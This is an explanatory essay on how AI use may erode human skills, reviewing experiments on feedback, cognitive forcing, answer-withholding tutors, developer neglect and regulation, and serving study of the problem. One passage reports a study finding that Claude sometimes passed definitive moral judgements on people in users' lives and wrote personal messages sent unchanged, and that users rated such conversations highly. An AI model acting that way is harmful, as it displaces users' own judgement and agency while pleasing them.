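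People may also need a skill to check the AI's work. Schneier, in *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, writes that he can recognize prose that sounds good but makes no sense only because he spent years learning to write. His public policy students lack that experience and take a confident essay as a sign of good ideas. If people lose the skill by using AI, they will become worse at noticing its errors. Bainbridge argued that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice people get for when it fails.

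The best objection is that checking work often takes less skill than doing it. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and engineers run automatic tests on code that an agent wrote. A second AI system could check the first, although two similar systems may make the same mistake. It is plausible but unproven that using AI makes people worse at spotting errors. The experiments with planted errors showed that people accept wrong answers, but did not test whether earlier AI use had made them more likely to do so.

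Some skills matter because they lead to others. To add 1/3 and 1/4, a student rewrites both with the denominator 12. She uses the same method in algebra to add 1/*x* and 1/(*x* + 1), with the denominator *x*(*x* + 1). If a tool has always added fractions for her, she has no method to extend to algebra. morphenius argues similarly that arithmetic prepares people for citizenship, because people who are uncomfortable with numbers cannot easily judge what it means for a programme to cost $20 billion or $300 million. Someone who knows that the United States has about 340 million people can work out that the first costs about $59 per person and the second less than a dollar.

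But people can be wrong about which steps are necessary. Critics expected classroom calculators to destroy arithmetic, but Work Shift's *AI Can't Augment What It Erodes* reports that students who used them regularly generally tried a wider range of ways to solve problems. A step also matters only if the skill it leads to matters. If AI systems also do the algebra, anyone who defends learning fractions as preparation for algebra has to explain why people still need algebra.

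Losing a skill to AI may be a harm when the skill is worth having for its own sake. The writer morphenius wanted to understand why the same mathematics describes exponential growth and rotation in a circle. This would normally have taken days or weeks to work out, but the AI system Claude supplied the key idea at once. morphenius was glad to have the idea but suspected that mathematicians feel their characteristic euphoria only after struggling with a problem themselves.

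Whether this reason applies depends on the person. The same writer refuses to let AI write prose but happily uses it to make pictures, having no wish to become an artist. AI that can do mathematics also doesn't stop anyone from doing it for pleasure, just as cars haven't stopped people from running. That point is weaker if the skill becomes hard to learn because nobody else practises it.

### When everyone loses the same skill

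A choice that is sensible for one person can have worse results when everyone makes it. Suppose 101 people vote on which of two policies would reduce unemployment, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because it is unlikely that more than half of them will be wrong. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

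Now suppose the voters all follow one AI system that is right 90 percent of the time. Each voter is more likely to be right than before, but the majority is now right only 90 percent of the time, because they all make the same mistakes. Real voters share newspapers and friends, so they gain less from their numbers than the theorem implies. They would also lose less by following AI if they used several systems that made different mistakes.

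In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) argues that losing skills is more a social problem than a personal failing. She distinguishes particular skills, such as basket-weaving or coding, from core human capacities: to know, to create, to form meaningful relationships and to exert one's will. Losing a particular skill may be harmless and may free time for another. But she thinks exercising the core capacities well is part of living well, so losing them is always concerning. She illustrates the value of exercising them with Everest, where reaching the summit is an achievement for someone who climbs it but not for someone who arrives by helicopter.

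People develop these capacities slowly, by practising with others who can teach them and who show that the capacities are worth having. Ferdman calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" if they offer few chances for this practice and discourage people from looking for more. A washing machine doesn't make a home capacity-hostile, since it removes only drudgery. An assistant that plans someone's day, settles their quarrels and advises them on their career might, because that person can end up following plans instead of forming them. Ferdman doesn't object to handing over some planning if people then use their capacities elsewhere.

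Ferdman concludes that telling people to resist is not enough, because only "virtuous superheroes" would keep choosing the harder way. Schneier's classroom experience supports her conclusion. He explains to every class why they should write their own assignments, but students still use AI, partly because they fear looking worse than classmates who do.

Her claim that core capacities are already declining has less support. She cites Gerlich's survey and the Polish colonoscopy study, among others, but neither of these two measured a capacity as broad as the ability to know or to form relationships. Her view of a good life is also open to dispute. Someone who thinks well-being consists of happiness would count a lost capacity as a harm only if losing it made people less happy.

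*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to worry about society-wide reliance on AI. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers earn about 60 percent of America's national income and can strike. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to educate people and keep some of their goodwill. If AI systems do most of this work, those in power lose that reason to serve people. The paper compares such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily neglect their citizens.

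They argue that earlier machines did not have this effect, because people could move on to other tasks, but that AI may take over those tasks too. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop developing a skill because they expect AI to take it over. If a hospital trains fewer radiologists for this reason, it will later have to rely on AI whether or not the AI is ready.

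This argument is only partly about skill. People could keep every ability they have and still lose influence if AI did the same work more cheaply, so practice alone would not protect them. Losing skills would mainly make that loss of influence harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues argue from history and economic reasoning, and have not measured a loss of influence caused by AI. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing one.

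Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society drifting towards disaster without serious opposition. He notes that people have historically interpreted new technologies, organized against them and changed their course. He expects conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, so he thinks a gradual, unopposed decline is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that companies that profit from replacing people can use their money to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise stop them. The evidence so far is too limited to decide between these predictions.

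### Arithmetic, X-rays and opinions

These reasons give different verdicts on different skills.

| Reason to keep the skill | Mental arithmetic | Reading an X-ray | Forming a moral or political opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool may fail | Weak, because calculators are cheap and everywhere | Strong for a hospital, which needs a backup | Weak, because most opinions can wait |
| Checking the tool | A rough estimate is usually enough | Depends on how accurate the AI is | Strong, because there is often no agreed answer to check against |
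| A step to other skills | Strong for children | Strong for trainees | Strong, because people learn to judge by judging |
| Valued for itself | By a few people | Rarely, because patients want the right diagnosis | By most people |
| Effect if everyone loses it | Small | Nobody is left to train new doctors | Many votes express one system's judgement |

Getting slower at mental arithmetic does most adults little harm, as long as they can still tell when an answer is far off. Someone who multiplies 23 by 48 on a calculator and gets 11,040 should recognize that the answer is near 20 × 50, or 1,000, and that they probably pressed an extra key. A child who never learns arithmetic loses more, because later mathematics builds on it.

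Whether a radiologist's loss of skill at reading X-rays is a harm depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a system misreads 20 of 1,000 images. A radiologist who would misread 50 alone can still improve its results if she overrules it only when she is sure. If she corrects ten of its errors and introduces four of her own, 14 remain. If she lost her skill, six more patients per thousand would have their X-rays misread. But suppose a later system makes only four errors, and she corrects two of them and still introduces four. That leaves six errors, so patients would be better off if she didn't overrule the system.

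These numbers are invented, but they show that a hospital can't decide whether to preserve a doctor's skill without measuring the doctor and the AI together. Even with the better system, the hospital would need some people who could read images when the system failed and judge whether the next version was safe. Natali (2025) warns that trainees who rely on AI may get too little practice with difficult cases. One radiologist's loss of skill may therefore be harmless if others in the department keep it, but serious if a whole generation loses it.

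Moral and political opinions can't be checked for accuracy the way readings of X-rays can. An operation can show whether a doctor or an AI system was right about a fracture, but nothing comparable shows who was right about assisted dying. It also matters that an opinion is one's own. A voter who can explain her choice only by saying that a chatbot recommended it has given up some of her say in how she is governed, even if the recommendation was good.

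*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a short conference abstract, reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts leaving tasks to calculators and robot vacuum cleaners, but proposes protecting the abilities to make informed decisions about one's life, to take part in democracy, and to make moral and value-based judgements. One of its reasons for protecting moral judgement is that AI cannot simulate it. Relying on this reason is risky, because it would no longer hold if AI came to reason well about morality. The argument that citizens should govern themselves is safer because it doesn't depend on what AI can do.

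Consulting a chatbot for opinions becomes a loss when people stop weighing its answers. Otherwise it is much like taking opinions from churches, parties and friends, as people have always done, and a voter who asks it for the best case against her own view may end up judging better. There is some evidence that people accept its answers about their private lives without weighing them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found cases in which it passed definitive moral judgement on people in the user's life, or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

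Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to disempower the user, but such conversations were much more common on topics such as relationships, and the potential for disempowerment became more common over time. The study examined conversations, not what users could do afterwards, so it doesn't show that anyone became worse at moral judgement. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, which suggests that user satisfaction is a poor way to detect this risk.

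## Ways to use and design AI that preserve effort and skill

People who want to keep or build a skill can change how they use AI, developers can change what their assistants do, and schools and employers can require some work without AI. Researchers have tested changes in use and design in randomized experiments, usually over short periods. The evidence for requiring unaided work comes mainly from older research on practice and testing.

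### Telling people how much they have handed over

In their fraction experiment, Maier and colleagues tested two ways to discourage people from copying answers while leaving the answers available. After each of ten practice problems, some participants read a short message that a language model had written from the record of their work. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem. A bar chart showed where the work fell on a four-step scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The messages did not tell participants to ask for less help.

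Other participants were in the points scheme, which awarded fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had requested. Another group got both the messages and the points scheme.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
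| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The researchers compared the two groups that received feedback with the two AI groups that did not. Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for the full answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95 percent interval 0.22 to 1.00). It raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). In simple averages, the share of test problems solved was five or six percentage points higher with feedback.

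Both results come from one-sided tests and would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in two-sided tests. People who received only feedback scored about the same as people who had practised without AI. Feedback may therefore have prevented a small loss, but it did not make AI a better way to practise than working alone.

Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting runs of copying. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with feedback (38 percent) as without it (39 percent). But after asking for one answer, people with feedback asked for the next one 56 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for people without feedback. Feedback did not make people better at predicting their own test scores, so they may have copied less for a simpler reason, such as disliking a message after every problem saying that the assistant had done the work. If so, the effect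 could fade as people got used to the messages, which the experiment could not detect because the test came immediately after practice.

The points discouraged people from using the assistant at all. Participants with points alone asked for help on 23 percent fewer problems than those with AI only, although they lost no points for requesting guidance. When they did ask for help, they still requested the full answer 63 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for those with feedback alone. Their lower test score could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the points helped.

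Maier and colleagues suggest that an ordinary assistant could give similar feedback, for example by telling a student that it has solved five problems of the same kind for her that week. They also suggest buttons such as "Check my attempt" beside an exercise, which would make a useful request as easy as asking for the answer. They have not tested either idea outside their experiment.

Teachers can also train people before they use AI. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop on AI accepted 52 percent of the vague prompts they were offered, while other students accepted 67 percent. The workshop students also judged the AI's answers more accurately. These results don't show how well the students can work without AI.

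### Answering before the AI does

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. For instance, a doctor would record her own diagnosis before seeing the system's suggestion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as a form of "cognitive forcing" and cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues.

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such designs reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations, at least in one-off decisions. Explanations can lead people to accept more wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

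Cognitive forcing does not always work either. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. These people also copied more answers in the fraction experiment, so those who most need such a design may benefit least from it.

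Those studies measured over-reliance, but there is also some evidence about learning. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people who wrote an outline before using AI did not write worse essays afterwards. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) cites a mathematics experiment in which AI explanations improved students' test scores most when the students had tried the problems first.

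Zhi and her co-authors also ran an experiment with 393 people, who read conflicting documents about a civic decision and wrote an essay defending a choice. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to have a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

People who started without AI wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than those who had it from the start when they had 30 minutes, but people who had AI from the start wrote better essays when they had only 10. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in all conditions, so they may not have noticed the effect.

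Starting alone is therefore good advice for someone with enough time, but an employee with ten minutes left may do better work by asking AI right away. Because these findings combine people who received AI late with people who never had it, they support starting alone more strongly than bringing in AI at the end. The essays were part of the task, so they do not show whether anyone became better at writing the next one without AI.

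### Tutors that hold back answers

Developers can also have the assistant give hints instead of solutions. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, students who used a tutor of this kind avoided the learning loss that an ordinary chatbot caused, but they learned no more than students without AI.

AI companies now offer similar tutors as options in their general assistants. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's Study Mode, which leads students through a problem with questions and hints, and Gemini's Guided Learning, which explains ideas gradually and checks understanding. Anthropic offers a Learning Mode for Claude. In October 2025, the paper reported that nobody had yet systematically evaluated such features in live classrooms.

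OpenAI, which sells study mode, ran the main test of it, reported in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). It randomly assigned more than 300 college students preparing for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience to study with one of two versions of study mode or with ordinary online resources, such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. Students with study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into some students' study time, OpenAI found no clear difference.

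These results are early. Because no group used ordinary ChatGPT, the trial can't show that holding back answers helped. Ordinary ChatGPT might have raised scores as much, and it did raise Middlebury undergraduates' scores in Contractor and Reyes's experiment.

OpenAI has since developed its own system for measuring learning over time and is studying it with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. A comment from Durham University, *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, expresses scepticism about a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. That is a reason to be cautious about future results, but the microeconomics result came from an exam, not the new measure.

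There is little independent evidence on these learning modes. *TeachLM* (2025) tested all three companies' modes in dozens of conversations and called their teaching abilities "rudimentary". The assistants sometimes gave away answers or failed to deal with a student's confusion. The test was informal, the researchers were presenting their own teaching model, and the companies may have improved their products since.

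*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British schools of LearnLM, a Google model for teaching that is also part of Guided Learning. The paper reached the favourable conclusion in its title, but human tutors supervised LearnLM's sessions, so the trial is a poor guide to what happens when a student uses such a tool alone.

How an AI tutor withholds answers also matters. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) gave each of 132 programming students one of four assistants, none of which would write the solution. Two assistants only asked questions, and two gave brief explanations. One of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code.

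One assistant could see students' code but only asked questions. Students who used it rated its help in finishing the tasks at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and one called it "super rigid". The other three assistants averaged between 4.1 and 4.3. There was no clear difference in how well the four groups understood a bug they had fixed. No group worked without AI or with an unrestricted chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether any of the assistants protected learning.

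### When students switch the tutor off

A tutor that holds back answers can help only students who keep using it. In Eastwood's experiment, 20 of the 132 students said they had also used another chatbot, usually because they found the guidance inadequate. The true share may have been higher, because the researchers excluded students who never used the assigned assistant.

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied an AI teaching assistant that normally refused to write code but had a "See Solution" button that removed the restriction. Of 885 students who worked on three programming tasks, half used the button at least once and 14 percent used it on all three. Their reasons included needing help, lack of time, poor self-control and curiosity.

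Students who used the button on every task averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. One week's exercises could hardly have caused a gap that large, so weaker students were probably more likely to press the button. These students may have needed the help, but they also had the most to gain from practice. The teachers had told all students they were welcome to use the button, which probably increased its use.

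*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a similar experience with a question-asking tutor that its author, a university teacher, built for about 15 students. He found the tutor excellent for students willing to engage and useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

Liu and colleagues expect tools that ask questions, and limits on time spent with AI, to help only at the margins. They call such measures "band-aids" because people would still be tempted to hand over their thinking to AI on a large scale. They want developers to train AI systems for what people can later do without them, as well as for immediate satisfaction. They did not test any of these measures, and their alternative would be hard to carry out because developers would need to know how users perform without the product.

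### Practice and tests without AI

Aviation is the usual model for scheduled practice. Pilots must fly regularly to keep certain privileges, but none of the airline pilots in Casner's simulator study still practised navigating by radio beacon. To stay skilled at the parts of a job that a machine has taken over, people have to practise those parts without the machine, not just keep doing the job. The older flying research suggests giving priority to procedures and other mental work, because those skills faded faster than control of the aircraft.

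When doctors work without AI to maintain their skills, they may miss disease that it would have helped them find. Suppose that on one day each month, a doctor performs ten colonoscopies without AI. If AI raises her detection rate by eight percentage points, the average in randomized trials, she will find adenomas in about ten fewer patients a year than if she always used it. She could instead practise on recorded procedures, marking suspicious spots before the AI's marks appear. Recordings would not let her practise steering the camera, but she already does that every day.

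No randomized experiment appears to have tested whether scheduled practice protects professionals' skills from AI. The Japanese and Polish doctors both switched between working with and without AI, with opposite results. Neither study compared them with doctors who always had AI, so neither can show whether the unaided work protected their skills.

Schools have good reasons to test students without AI. Recalling material helps students remember it, so they learn from the test itself. These tests also show what students can do on their own, which homework marks can hide. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly chose 75 of the 153 students in a course on mathematical proofs to get an AI support system earlier than the rest. Students did better on homework when they used AI, but on a midterm without it the two groups averaged 70.0 and 71.5, a difference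 that chance could easily explain.

Students may also rely on AI less if they know they will be tested without it, as Maier's participants may have done. But Shen and Tamkin's engineers also knew about their quiz, and those with AI still learned less than those without it.

The teacher whose students could open another chatbot in a different tab now has each of them defend their work in conversation with him. These conversations are hard to fake and let students use AI freely for the project itself, but at 20 minutes each, they would take five hours for his 15 students and about 345 hours for the 1,034 enrolled in the course that Kapoor and colleagues studied.

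### Why developers may neglect the problem

Many of these remedies depend on AI companies and researchers taking an interest in them. To see whether they do, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers published in 2025, they found more than 2,000 on AI safety, but only 10 on threats to cognitive or mental health and none on deskilling.

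The researchers searched for each topic with a list of keywords. For deskilling, the list was "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". They could not check thousands of papers by hand, so they inspected the results and made the search terms more specific to reduce false matches. They say readers should treat the counts as a general trend.

This search would miss a paper that described the same problem as "skill formation" or "learning loss". It also left out conferences on how people use computers, where Lee and colleagues presented their survey of office workers and Zhi and colleagues presented their experiment on access timing. The result is good evidence that people who build AI models rarely publish on deskilling at their main conferences, but it doesn't show that nobody studies it.

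Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched technical reports and similar documents for seven series of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. This time they checked the matches by hand. Companies regularly discussed risks such as hate speech and cyberattacks, but paid little attention to how over-reliance might affect users' thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that public documents are probably an incomplete record of what companies do.

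They suggest several reasons for the neglect, based largely on their own judgement. Laws already require companies to deal with some other risks, and academic researchers tend to follow the industry's priorities. Deskilling is also harder to detect than hateful content, which a reviewer can recognize by reading it, because a reply that does a student's homework looks helpful.

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that encouraging people to use AI less would reduce AI companies' traffic and possibly their income. The loss of income is clearest for companies that charge by use or show advertising. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from another question and has to pay for the computing, but it still benefits when subscribers feel unable to work without its product.

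### Proposals for assistants and regulators

Chalkidis and Søgaard's first proposal is "critical AI feedback", in which an assistant sometimes asks users to reflect or contribute before it completes a task. When they instructed DeepSeek V3.2 to protect users' thinking skills, it responded to a recipe request with questions about the user's preferences and ingredients instead of immediately giving a long answer. Developers could also reward such behaviour during training.

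They illustrated the idea with three conversations and did not test it on users. Questions alone may not preserve a skill. For example, someone who tells an assistant what is in the fridge has taken part in the conversation but has not practised cooking. Eastwood's results also suggest that people can find an assistant unhelpful if it only asks questions.

The second proposal is to get people to take breaks from AI. With "soft" measures, the assistant would suggest a break when it detected over-reliance, and with "hard" measures, it would shut down after a fixed amount of use. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that free plans already cut people off for hours, though for financial reasons. They think hard measures are probably necessary because people can ignore suggestions. But people can also get around a shutdown by opening a competitor's assistant.

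In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) propose replacing some general chatbots with tools for particular tasks, a more fundamental change to the product. They argue that older tools kept people involved in intermediate steps. A spreadsheet, for example, shows its assumptions in formulas the user can inspect. This involvement may help preserve skill, but they present that as an argument, not an experimental result.

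Because companies have weak incentives to act alone, Chalkidis and Søgaard also want public information campaigns and regulation. They found that most countries' AI rules do not directly address deskilling or addiction. An exception is China, whose internet regulator has announced provisional measures for AI services that imitate people. These include reminders and limits on use, although their exact scope is unclear. The European Union's AI Act promotes AI literacy and bans deliberate subliminal manipulation, but an assistant can weaken a user's skills without such manipulation.

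### Lessons from tobacco, alcohol and gambling

Chalkidis and Søgaard compare soft measures to the warnings that tobacco, alcohol and betting companies put on their products. They think these warnings mainly inform the public and do little to discourage people who are already addicted. A general warning that AI can weaken skills would also be hard to word accurately, because the effect depends on the skill and on how people use the tool. The feedback in the fraction experiment is more promising because it was about what people had just done.

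Taxes on cigarettes and alcohol discourage nearly all consumption, which makes sense when most of it carries some risk. A tax on AI would discourage a student from asking for an explanation as much as from copying an essay. The points in the fraction experiment had a similar weakness, since people asked for less help of every kind.

Limits on time spent with AI suit companionship and role-play better than study and work. Some people who use AI for companionship or role-play describe failing to cut down. A student, however, may learn more from an hour spent questioning an assistant about a proof than from a minute spent copying one.

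Age limits on AI are easier to justify for learning, where the concern is that children have not yet acquired the skills the tool can replace. Alcohol laws have a different rationale, which is partly that children are more vulnerable to alcohol. A school could keep answer-giving assistants out of early arithmetic lessons and allow them later, much as teachers decide when pupils may use calculators. A ban on all AI for children would also remove tutors that might help them.

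The most useful lesson may come from gambling, where people can ask casinos or betting sites to exclude them for a fixed period. They decide while they are calm, and the exclusion still applies when they are tempted. Some AI users seem to want something similar, since "no tips" was the chess players' most popular choice for future training. An assistant could let a student block full solutions until after an exam, without letting her undo the block early. She could still open another chatbot, just as an excluded gambler can find another casino, so the block would work better if it covered several companies' products. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI, but it would restrict only people who had asked for it.
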